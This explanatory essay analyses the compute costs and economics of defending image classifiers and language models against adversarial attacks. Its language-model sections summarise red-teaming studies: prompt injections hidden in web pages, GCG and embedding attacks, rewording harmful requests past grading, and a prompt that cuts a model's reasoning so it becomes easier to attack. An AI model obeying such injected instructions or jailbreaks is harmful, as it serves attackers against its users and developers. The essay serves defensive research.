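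The proofs convert logical formulas into networks. Deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes it true is an NP-hard problem. In the first proof, Marro and Lombardi gave the network one input per variable, started every input at ½ and set ε to ½, so the attacker can move each input anywhere between 0 and 1. Inputs above ½ count as true. The network changes its answer only if the inputs make the formula true, so a method that found an attack whenever one existed could also decide whether any formula can be made true. In the second proof, the network's weights represent some of the variables and its inputs represent the rest. The weights are robust if they keep the formula false whatever inputs the attacker chooses.

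The weights in that proof can only be 0 or 1. The proof needs some restriction like this, because a developer free to choose any weights could set them all to zero. The network would then give the same answer to every input, whatever the perturbation. In practice, developers can't do this because the network must also classify ordinary images accurately.

### A direction but not a size

Both theorems are about the worst case, so they do not rule out attacks that work quickly on most real networks. PGD is such an attack. The proofs use networks that encode logic puzzles, unlike the networks people train to recognise photographs.

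In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved that one gradient step usually changes the answer of a two-layer network with random weights. The step's length is about 1/√d of the input's length, where d is the number of input values. For an image with 3,072 values, that is less than 2%. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) has a similar result for a broader family of networks. These proofs show that NP-hardness alone doesn't protect a network, but they don't carry over directly to trained networks, let alone adversarially trained ones, because random networks haven't learned anything.

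In Marro and Lombardi's experiments on 18 small networks, finding a nearly optimal adversarial example took far less compute than proving that no closer one existed. For about 2,300 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they measured the distance to the nearest image that a network would classify differently. The networks had at most 80,000 parameters. An exact solver used most of a computing budget of about 45,000 core-hours, or roughly one core-hour per image and network, and left 12% of the MNIST cases and 16% of the CIFAR-10 cases unresolved. A pool of ordinary attacks, with settings chosen for speed, took about 8 hours on a single desktop computer, which is less than a second per case. The distances it found were on average 2% to 5% too long.

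The theorems are also irrelevant to the size of the training multiplier. Adversarial training produces a network that resists attacks on some images, without solving the Σ₂ᵖ-hard problem. If the conjecture is right, no fast method can find robust weights in every case where they exist, which is a reason to expect imperfect defences. But the conjecture doesn't predict whether a defence will keep 45% robust accuracy or 90%.

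Marro and Lombardi argue that the theorems help explain why attackers keep breaking new defences. They point out that logic puzzles of the "there exists, for all" kind are much harder to solve in practice than those with a single "there exists". This is plausible, but there is also a simpler explanation for the broken defences, which is that many developers tested them with weak attacks.

The difficulty of robust learning also depends on the kind of model. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (2019) gives an efficient algorithm for learning robust classifiers that compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. If the classifier can also use products of two inputs, robust learning becomes computationally hard unless the learner accepts less robustness than the best classifier offers. Neural networks can represent far more complicated functions than either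 kind of classifier.

### Attacking every input before answering

The theorem about training doesn't apply to a defender who checks inputs as they arrive. Marro and Lombardi proposed one such defence, Counter-Attack, mainly to show this. The system attacks each input. If the attack finds an image within ε of the input that the network classifies differently, the input is too close to a decision boundary, and the system rejects it or passes it to a person or a slower model.

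This works because distance is symmetric. Suppose an attacker changes a photograph x into x′, less than ε away, and the network labels the two differently. Then x is also less than ε from x′, so an attack on x′ can find x. If the system uses an exact attack, it flags every adversarial example less than ε from the original photograph.

To get past the check, an attacker has to make a larger change and find a misclassified image whose neighbours within ε all get the same class. Marro and Lombardi proved that this "there exists, for all" problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. Running the defence is only NP-hard, so attacking is now harder than defending. They also proved that attacking a classifier that runs quickly is never harder than NP, so a defender can push the attacker's problem above NP only by making the classifier hard to run.

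Like the other theorems, this one is about the worst case. Marro and Lombardi expect the defence to be easy to fool if the attacker can make changes much larger than ε. In the extreme case, the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog.

False alarms are a bigger practical problem, since Counter-Attack also flags unaltered images that lie near a decision boundary. AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from about 87% to 44%, so a check as strong as AutoAttack would flag at least 43% of unaltered images at the same perturbation budget. It would flag all of them for an ordinary network. Marro and Lombardi therefore describe the method as a complement to robust training.

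An exact attack is infeasible for networks of a useful size, so a real system would use something like PGD. An alarm would still be correct, but the absence of one would not prove that the input was safe. On the small networks, the distances from the attack pool tracked the exact ones so closely (R² above 0.99) that a simple linear correction could correct most of the error. Nobody knows whether this holds for large networks, where the exact distances are unavailable.

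With PGD-20 as the check, answering a query takes the compute of 41 forward passes instead of 1. An attacker who makes a 20-step attack and runs the check on every intermediate image needs at least 840 passes instead of 40. The check therefore multiplies the compute for the attack by 21 and the compute for each answer by 41, so the reversal in the theorem doesn't apply to the compute used in this version.

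### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing is a more established defence. The system makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, and returns the class that the network chooses most often. A small perturbation can't change the vote much because the noise is spread over a wide area around the image. If the most common class has probability p under noise with standard deviation σ, and p is above ½, no perturbation with an overall size (ℓ2 distance) below

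R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Unlike a robust accuracy figure, this guarantee covers every attack, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

The system can only estimate p by sampling. The procedure, described in *Robust and Accurate* (2022), uses a small batch of samples to pick the class and a much larger one to compute a lower confidence bound on p. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), the standard numbers were 100 samples for the first step and 100,000 for the second. A certified answer therefore takes about 100,100 forward passes, 2,500 times the compute of a PGD-20 attack. According to *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021), certifying one CIFAR-10 image this way took about 15 seconds. At that speed, the 10,000 test images would take nearly 42 hours.

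Certification needs many samples because the confidence bound on p limits the radius. Even if 1,000 samples all agree, the lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is only 0.993, which gives a radius of about 2.5σ. With 100,000 unanimous samples the radius is 3.8σ, so a hundred times the compute increases the largest certifiable radius by about half. A system that needs only the majority answer, without a certificate, can use far fewer samples.

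Smoothing still requires special training, because the developer has to train the network on noisy images for it to classify them well. One common method combines the noise with adversarial training. A developer who uses it spends compute on both adversarial training and smoothing at inference time.

### Reconstructing the clean input

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, compare a reactive defence, which runs at inference time, with one used during training. The reactive defence treats each input as the possible result of an attack on some unknown clean input. For each training example in a sample, it estimates how likely an attacker would have been to turn that example into the input received. It then averages the network's predictions for those examples, weighted by these likelihoods. By default it uses 100 training examples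 and 5 versions of the network's parameters, so it combines 500 predictions.

| Dataset | Ordinary inference (ms) | Reactive defence (ms) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST images | 1.60 | 2,470 | 1,544 |
| Wine quality | 0.63 | 3.39 | 5.4 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.65 | 3.47 | 5.3 |
| California housing | 0.62 | 3.44 | 5.5 |

The overhead may be acceptable for the last three datasets, which are small tables of numbers. It is enormous for images, even though MNIST digits have only 784 pixels. The system also has to keep training data in memory.

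The alternative is to train on a random mixture of noisy and attacked examples. On MNIST this raised training time from 2.48 to 4.69 milliseconds per batch and added no time at inference. The reactive defence's extra time on a single digit equals the extra training time for about 1,100 batches.

The reactive defence was slower but more robust. Under a 50-step PGD attack it kept 81% accuracy, compared with 70% for the trained defence and 6% for an undefended network. On clean digits it was less accurate, at 89% compared with 97% for the trained defence. A developer would need a strong reason to accept that trade-off and use 1,500 times as much compute per answer.

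### Longer reasoning in language models

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the developer or user can set how long it should be. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. They did not adversarially train the models for the tasks.

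In the simplest tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two tags. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. Some attacks filled the text with examples of the wrong behaviour, and others used a second language model that made up to 25 attempts and learned from its failures. More attacker effort raised the success rate, but for a fixed amount of effort the rate usually fell towards zero as the target model reasoned for longer. The same happened with prompt injection, where the attacker hid instructions in a web page the model was reading.

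Zaremba and colleagues also ran a gradient attack on the model's embeddings. Longer reasoning helped the model resist it on nearly all the tasks, but the attack still worked well if the attacker could optimise enough embeddings at once. For harmful requests, where the rules leave room for interpretation, an attacker using a language model succeeded within a few attempts no matter how long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the grading, because the attacker often reworded a request until answering it no longer clearly broke the rules.

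Forty human testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, 15.6 to 16.8 at the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Going from the lowest level to the highest roughly doubled the testers' work, which is useful, but their success rate remained well above zero.

Attackers can also target the length of a model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini think less and so become easier to attack, though it worked less well on o1-preview. At all but the lowest reasoning level, attacks also succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than on typical cases, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops. An attacker who could cause such loops would weaken the defence and increase the defender's compute use.

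Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the main result on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They forced each model to reason for a set number of tokens, from 100 to 16,000. The share of prompt injections that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. Reasoning length made little difference to how often models refused harmful requests.

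Their main objection is that Zaremba and colleagues assume the attacker can't see the reasoning. If every token has a probability p of containing something the attacker wants, the chance that it appears somewhere in L tokens is

1 − (1 − p)^L

With p = 0.0001, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning itself, robustness to prompt injection in one 14-billion-parameter model fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning grew longer. They say the practical risk depends on the attacker's goal. The drop matters a great deal if the model is guarding a password and the attacker can read its reasoning, but much less if the attacker needs to control the final answer. Hiding the reasoning only partly solves the problem, because a model that uses tools can take a harmful action before it finishes thinking.

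*Safety Paradox* (2026) tested a newer jailbreak and found that more reasoning protected OpenAI's models but had an inconsistent or harmful effect on several models from other developers.

### Why adversarial training makes inference compute more useful

Images were a weakness in the OpenAI experiments. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) points out that attacks on one set of altered images still succeeded 39% of the time at the longest reasoning setting, compared with 46% at the start. The paper suggests that a model can't follow its instructions on an input it fails to represent properly, however long it reasons. Extra inference compute should therefore help more if the model has already been trained on similar attacked data.

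They tested this on three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. One had no adversarial training, one had a light dose in its image encoder, and one had adversarial training throughout. A PGD attacker altered an image to make the model give a chosen wrong answer, such as "cube" for the shape of a football. To add inference compute, McDonald and colleagues put a sentence with the correct description in the prompt, told the model to trust the text over the image, and repeated the sentence up to five times. The table gives the average number of PGD steps to success over 12 image and question pairs:

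| Adversarial training | Budget | No defensive text | One sentence | Five repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |
| None | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| Light | 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |

With a budget of 16/255, the attack never succeeded against the heavily trained model within 100 steps. The defensive text helped the lightly trained model more at this smaller budget, which fits the hypothesis, because the attacked images were closer to its training images.

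For the heavily trained model, about 40 extra words containing the right answer made the attack take 2.5 times as many steps. A real system wouldn't have the right answer to include. The attack also still takes little compute, at about 126 passes for 63 steps.

A more realistic test used 200 images that other researchers had altered to fool different models. The extra compute was spent on a written chain of reasoning, which raised accuracy from 38.0% to 44.5% for the version with no adversarial training, from 56.0% to 65.5% for the light version and from 62.0% to 73.0% for the heavy one. McDonald and colleagues count only the last two gains as statistically significant. The first gain is only six images smaller than the second, so this comparison alone would be weak evidence that the two versions benefit differently.

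Results from two much larger models support the hypothesis better. Llama 3.2 Vision 90B gained half a point from reasoning on the altered images and 5 points on the clean versions, while Qwen2.5-VL 72B gained 5 and 10.5 points. Size alone therefore didn't make reasoning effective against the attack. In a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model, thousands of reasoning tokens per image brought a significant gain only after McDonald and colleagues had adversarially fine-tuned the image encoder. If the pattern holds more widely, developers can't replace adversarial training with inference compute, because the inference compute depends partly on that training to be effective.

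### One bill or a bill for every query

A developer pays for adversarial training once, while the cost of an inference-time defence grows with traffic. The 100-million-image CIFAR-10 run discussed earlier took 2.4 billion forward passes more than ordinary training on the same images. Dividing that figure by the extra passes per query gives the number of queries after which an inference-time defence has used more compute:

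| Defence | Extra forward passes per query | Queries to match the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-Attack with PGD-20 | 40 | 60 million |
| Counter-Attack with AutoAttack, on an image that passes | about 9,800 | 245,000 |
| Randomized smoothing with a certificate | about 100,100 | 24,000 |

The first number is again the break-even number for PGD-20 attacks, but here queries from honest users also count towards it, so a busy service will reach it much sooner.

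For language models, the compute spent on longer reasoning at inference soon exceeds the compute spent on adversarial training. The CAPO run of Xhonneux and colleagues took 553,000 passes, or about 55 million tokens at 100 tokens per pass. Wu and colleagues extended the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, which adds 15,900 tokens to every answer. On a model of the same size, these added tokens use more compute than the whole CAPO run after about 3,500 answers.

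The comparison somewhat overstates the compute that reasoning adds for defence, because reasoning also improves ordinary answers and a developer may use much of it anyway. The defender can also vary the amount of reasoning by query. Zaremba and colleagues suggest using more where the stakes are high, and a service that used the longest reasoning for only 1% of its queries would reach the CAPO total after about 350,000 answers instead of 3,500. But the service would have to recognise the high-stakes queries, and an attacker would try to make a dangerous one look routine.

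## When paying for adversarial training is worth it

For a small image classifier, the extra compute for adversarial training costs a few hundred dollars at current GPU prices. A busy service can easily lose more than that from the extra mistakes a robust network makes on ordinary images, so the decision depends mostly on how many attacks the developer expects and how much harm each one does. Compute matters more for very large models, where running attacks throughout training could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

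### The decision rule

Adversarial training is worth paying for if the losses it prevents exceed the costs it adds:

A × Δs × L > C + H × Δa × E

| Term | Meaning | Once or recurring |
|---|---|---|
| A | Number of attacked inputs while the network is in service | Recurring |
| Δs | Drop in the attack success rate | Applies to every attack |
| L | Loss from one successful attack | Recurring |
| C | Extra cost of training | Once per training run |
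| H | Number of honest queries | Recurring |
| Δa | Loss of clean accuracy | Applies to every honest query |
| E | Loss from one error on an honest query | Recurring |

If traffic doubles and the share of attacks stays the same, every term except the training compute, C, doubles. Training compute therefore matters less for a busy service than for a quiet one.

The developer should measure Δs against the best attack available, not just the one used in training. For example, R2D2 stopped GCG completely in the *MixAT* comparison, but the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded fell by only 22.5 points. Counting only GCG would make the defence look almost four times as valuable as it was.

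### A small classifier in dollars

Adversarially training a WideResNet-70-16 on 100 million images takes about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs more than ordinary training. An H100 GPU rented for $2.95 an hour in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). If the GPU has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% utilisation, it performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the rate Bartoldson and colleagues use. At that rate, the extra training takes about 132 GPU-hours and costs about $390.

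The price depends on where the developer rents. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that actual transactions averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At those rates, the run would cost between about $360 and $470. Utilisation matters more, since at 10% the same run would cost nearly $1,600.

Suppose a company uses this network to check 10 million clean photographs. Each error costs it 5 cents in staff time, and each successful attack costs it $20. Under Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling law, the network should have about 70% robust accuracy, so attacks that always worked before should now work about 30% of the time. This example assumes a 6-point loss of clean accuracy because Bunzel found that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks are on average 5.85 points less accurate on clean images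 than the best ordinary network.

The extra errors cost 10 million × 0.06 × $0.05 = $30,000, and compute brings the total to $30,390. Each attack is 70% less likely to succeed, which saves an average of $14 per attack. The defence therefore breaks even at about 2,170 attacks, or roughly one for every 4,600 honest photographs. If compute were free, it would break even at about 2,140 attacks.

If it faced 5,000 attacks, the company would lose $100,000 without the defence. With the defence, it would lose $30,000 to the attacks that still succeed and pay $30,390 for the defence, saving about $40,000. Compute accounts for only $390 of the defence's cost, and would be more than half of it only if the company checked fewer than about 130,000 photographs.

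This example leaves out engineers' salaries, which could easily exceed the GPU bill for a single run. It also leaves out failed training runs. At the same GPU price, the whole scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues would cost about $20,000. Running a larger network adds little, about $1.40 for all 10 million photographs even at 67 billion extra FLOPs each.

More seriously, the rule treats the number of attempts as fixed. If attackers can use any photograph and keep going until 5,000 attacks succeed, they need about 16,700 attempts instead of 5,000. The company still loses $100,000, plus the cost of the defence. It gets the full benefit only when each attacker needs a particular image or can make only a limited number of attempts.

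### The game between attacker and defender

*When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) models the decision as a game in which both sides act only when it is profitable. Each side has initial costs, costs that grow with use, and rewards. The attacker's initial costs include studying the target and training a substitute network. The attacker then pays to compute perturbations and perhaps to make each query. Successful attacks bring rewards, and failed ones may bring penalties. The defender pays for data, staff, training and inference, gains from correct answers and loses from errors.

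In the version they analyse, the defender chooses between an ordinary network and a robust one, and the attacker chooses whether to attack. Let O be the cost of one attack, R₊ the gain from a success and R₋ the penalty for a failure. Attacking pays if the success rate is above

μ = (O + R₋) / (R₊ + R₋)

Samsinger and colleagues argue that μ is close to zero in practice, because attacks cost little and attackers rarely face legal punishment. If so, a rational attacker will attack even when the chance of success is small.

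They assume that every error costs the defender the same, whether or not an attack caused it, and that training costs don't depend on which network the defender picks. If both networks also cost the same to run, the defender should use the ordinary one when the share of inputs under attack is at most

Δa / (Δa + Δs)

This is the decision rule with L = E and C = 0. Samsinger and colleagues put the threshold at about 17% for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. The accuracies that Shafahi and colleagues measured for the same kind of network give a threshold of 14.5%. For "free" training, the threshold is about 10%. The version that trains on each batch twice is the best choice between 10% and 30%, and the more robust version that trains on each batch eight times is best above 30%.

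Samsinger and colleagues conclude that the most important quantity may be the largest share of inputs the attacker can alter. They suggest that this share could be as low as 1%, in which case the defender might rationally use the ordinary network even though the attacker always attacks.

That conclusion depends on treating all errors as equally harmful. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold falls from 14.5% to 0.17%, or about one attack for every 590 honest queries. The conclusion also ignores the difference in training cost, which is reasonable when the difference is $390 but not for a very large model.

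The game also has an equilibrium in which both sides choose at random, but Samsinger and colleagues consider it unstable and unlikely in practice. Randomising makes more sense when attacks use a lot of resources. Sagduyu (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Defense Game for NextG Signal Classification*, studied a radio that sometimes makes deliberate errors so that a jammer can't learn when it will transmit. Neither side always gains by acting, because the errors waste transmissions when nobody is jamming and each attack uses some of the jammer's resources.

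### How much clean accuracy robustness costs

A developer can't apply the rule without knowing how accurate an ordinary network would be, and papers on robust networks rarely report this. In *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, Bunzel compared all 186 robust networks in four RobustBench rankings with ordinary ones. The table gives the average for each ranking, and its last column applies the formula of Samsinger and colleagues, assuming that an ordinary network misclassifies every attacked image.

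| Ranking | Clean accuracy lost against a matched design | Robust accuracy | Share of attacked inputs needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, change per pixel limited | 7.59 points | 53.44% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10, overall change limited | 3.50 points | 76.36% | 4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.47 points | 32.12% | 35% |
| ImageNet | 8.52 points | 46.69% | 15% |

About half of the matches use an ordinary network with a similar design, because nobody has published the accuracy of one with exactly the same design. This matters most for CIFAR-100, where counting only exact matches reduces the average loss in accuracy to 13.96 points.

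The captions to Bunzel's charts wrongly give the range of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 27% to 64%; his text lists a network with 75.28%. The averages in the table come from the leaderboard's entries, so this mistake shouldn't affect them.

Bunzel compares a 2-point loss of accuracy to an acceptable insurance premium and says that a 10-point loss may make a network unusable. But a loss that one business can afford can ruin another, because the cost also depends on the number of honest queries and the cost of each error.

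More training compute can reduce the loss of clean accuracy. The record CIFAR-10 network classifies about 93.7% of clean images correctly, 1.6 points below the figure that Bunzel uses for ordinary networks of a similar design. Its break-even share is about 2%, compared with 14.5% for the 2017 network. The training run would cost about $2,900 at the H100 price above, which is a small sum for that reduction. If the developer's alternative is the best ordinary network of any design, which classifies 99.5% correctly, the break-even share is about 7%.

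Another option is to combine a robust network with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS does this and comes within 4.27 points of the best ordinary network, the smallest gap among the 98 networks in its ranking.

### Very large training runs

Suppose an ordinary training run for a language model takes 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which costs about $100 million at the same GPU price and utilisation. Running a 10-step attack on the embeddings at every training step would multiply the compute by 7.7 and add about $680 million. Running a new five-step GCG attack for every example would multiply the compute by about 860 and add nearly $90 billion.

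Adversarial fine-tuning costs far less. If it used 0.1% of the compute for pretraining, which is within the range Canale found for small text classifiers, it would add about $100,000.

Suppose a model receives 10 billion honest requests, adversarial training makes it wrongly refuse 1% more of them, and each wrong refusal costs 1 cent. Suppose also that the training lowers the attack success rate by 50 percentage points and that a successful attack does $100 of damage on average.

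| Defence | Extra training | Extra wrong refusals | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-step attacks throughout training | $680 million | $1 million | 13.6 million |
| Fine-tuning at 0.1% of pretraining | $100,000 | $1 million | 22,000 |

Whether adversarial training is worth it depends on compute in the first case and on wrong refusals in the second. Attacking the model throughout training would have to prevent far more harm than fine-tuning to justify the extra compute, and no experiment has shown that it prevents that much more.

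The average damage is the hardest figure to estimate, because most successful jailbreaks may do no harm while a very few could be disastrous. If one success in 10 million led to $10 billion of damage, that alone would add $1,000 to the average. The first defence would then break even at about 1.2 million attacks.

GPU prices also change quickly. The H200's rental price rose 14.7% in one week in November, according to EconoTimes. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that prices for GPU rental and for the tokens that AI companies sell have moved in opposite directions this year. The costs of a developer who rents GPUs and an attacker who pays for each query can therefore diverge even if neither changes method.

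### Whether higher costs deter attackers

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defender doesn't need perfect robustness and should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers. Because these attackers have limited budgets and look for a return, raising the cost of an attack could work as well as lowering its success rate. Samsinger and colleagues' claim that μ is close to zero supports the opposing view. If gradient attacks cost almost nothing, making them somewhat more expensive will deter hardly anyone, and the defender benefits only if attacks fail more often.

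For image classifiers, the prices support the opposing view. A PGD-20 attack on a WideResNet-70-16 costs about $0.000006, so a dollar buys about 157,000 attacks. If a success is worth one cent and failures carry no penalty, attacking is profitable if at least one attempt in 1,600 works. Even a defence that made each attack a thousand times more expensive would raise the price to only about 0.6 cents.

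Compute costs could deter bulk abuse such as spam, where each success may be worth a tiny fraction of a cent. But those attackers can use universal perturbations, which cost even less per image. In *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024), Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues, the group behind the 2021 game, measured accuracy, robustness and both sides' compute for 300 combinations of network, training method and attack. They found that low-compute attacks researchers had dismissed as impractical, including universal perturbations and transfer attacks with only a few steps, can be a rational choice.

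Attacks on language models cost more, but they are still cheap. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiments, running GCG for up to ten steps on each of 200 harmful requests took 3 to 10 GPU-hours. Even at the H100's price, that is 4 to 15 cents per request, and the attacks without gradients cost about 1 cent. Safety training multiplied the compute needed to reach 50% success on Tulu 3 8B by 8.5 for GCG and by 2.8 for jailbreak templates. Either increase is too small to matter to an attacker who expects to gain even a few dollars.

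The compute needed also varied up to about fivefold between categories of harm within a single model. A high average therefore doesn't show that a model is safe from the most damaging requests, which may be among those that take the least compute.

Costs can deter attackers, but compute is a poor way to impose them because a few GPU-seconds cost far less than accounts, legal penalties and skilled labour.

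### Making failed attempts expensive

Penalties for failure can make adversarial training a much better deterrent. If an attack succeeds with probability p and compute is nearly free, attacking stops paying once

R₋ > R₊ × p / (1 − p)

The penalty has to be 99 times the gain from a successful attack for an ordinary network with p = 99%, but only 43% of the gain for a robust network with p = 30%. Adversarial training makes attacks fail more often, which gives the defender more chances to impose the penalty.

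This deterrent works only if the attacker has to submit failed attempts to the real system. Publishing the weights removes most of it, because anyone with a copy of the network can test every image privately and submit only those that work. This is consistent with Merkle and colleagues' finding that a rational defender would hide as much as possible about the system.

Attackers without the weights can also adapt to the penalties. Salmani and colleagues count the cost of an attack as

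total cost = c* × (flagged queries) + (other queries)

where c* is how many times more a flagged query costs than an unflagged one. Many attacks mix a flagged image with an altered version that gets through, and use binary search to find the mixture where the classifier's answer changes. Binary search always tests the midpoint, so about half of its queries get flagged. Salmani and colleagues instead test a point much closer to the unflagged end, at 1/(c* + 1) of the remaining distance.

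With c* = 1,000, the penalty makes binary search cost about 500 times as much as it would if all queries cost the same. A method adapted to the penalty reduces that cost by a factor of about 2.5, so an attacker who adapts still faces a roughly 200-fold increase. This is much larger than the increase from adversarial training alone.

In the decision rule, penalties reduce A by deterring attacks. They can also raise E, because honest users may lose their accounts if the system keeps flagging their photographs by mistake. A robust network makes more of these mistakes than an ordinary one, so combining it with strict penalties can drive away customers.

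### Who bears the cost

The developer pays for adversarial training, but other people often bear the losses from attacks. Suppose the photograph-checking company bears 10% of the loss from each successful attack and its customers bear the rest. Training then breaks even for the company at about 21,700 attacks instead of 2,170. Between those numbers, training would reduce everyone's combined losses but cost the company money.

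Customers may also bear most of the cost of ordinary errors. If the company pays only 10% of that cost too, it breaks even at about 2,420 attacks, close to the original figure. The two distortions nearly cancel because compute is a small part of the total. They don't cancel for the large language model with attacks throughout training, where the developer pays the whole $680 million. If it bears 10% of the other losses, it breaks even at about 136 million attacks, ten times the number that would justify the defence if everyone's costs and losses were counted.

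Liability could make developers give more weight to other people's losses, and prosecuting attackers would raise the penalty R₋. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning (2018)* examines how computer crime, copyright and tort law apply to attacks on machine learning, and finds that some kinds of attack are more likely to lead to liability than others. It recommends that researchers design systems with forensics in mind. An altered image may look ordinary, so without good records a victim may be unable to prove that an attack took place or identify the attacker.
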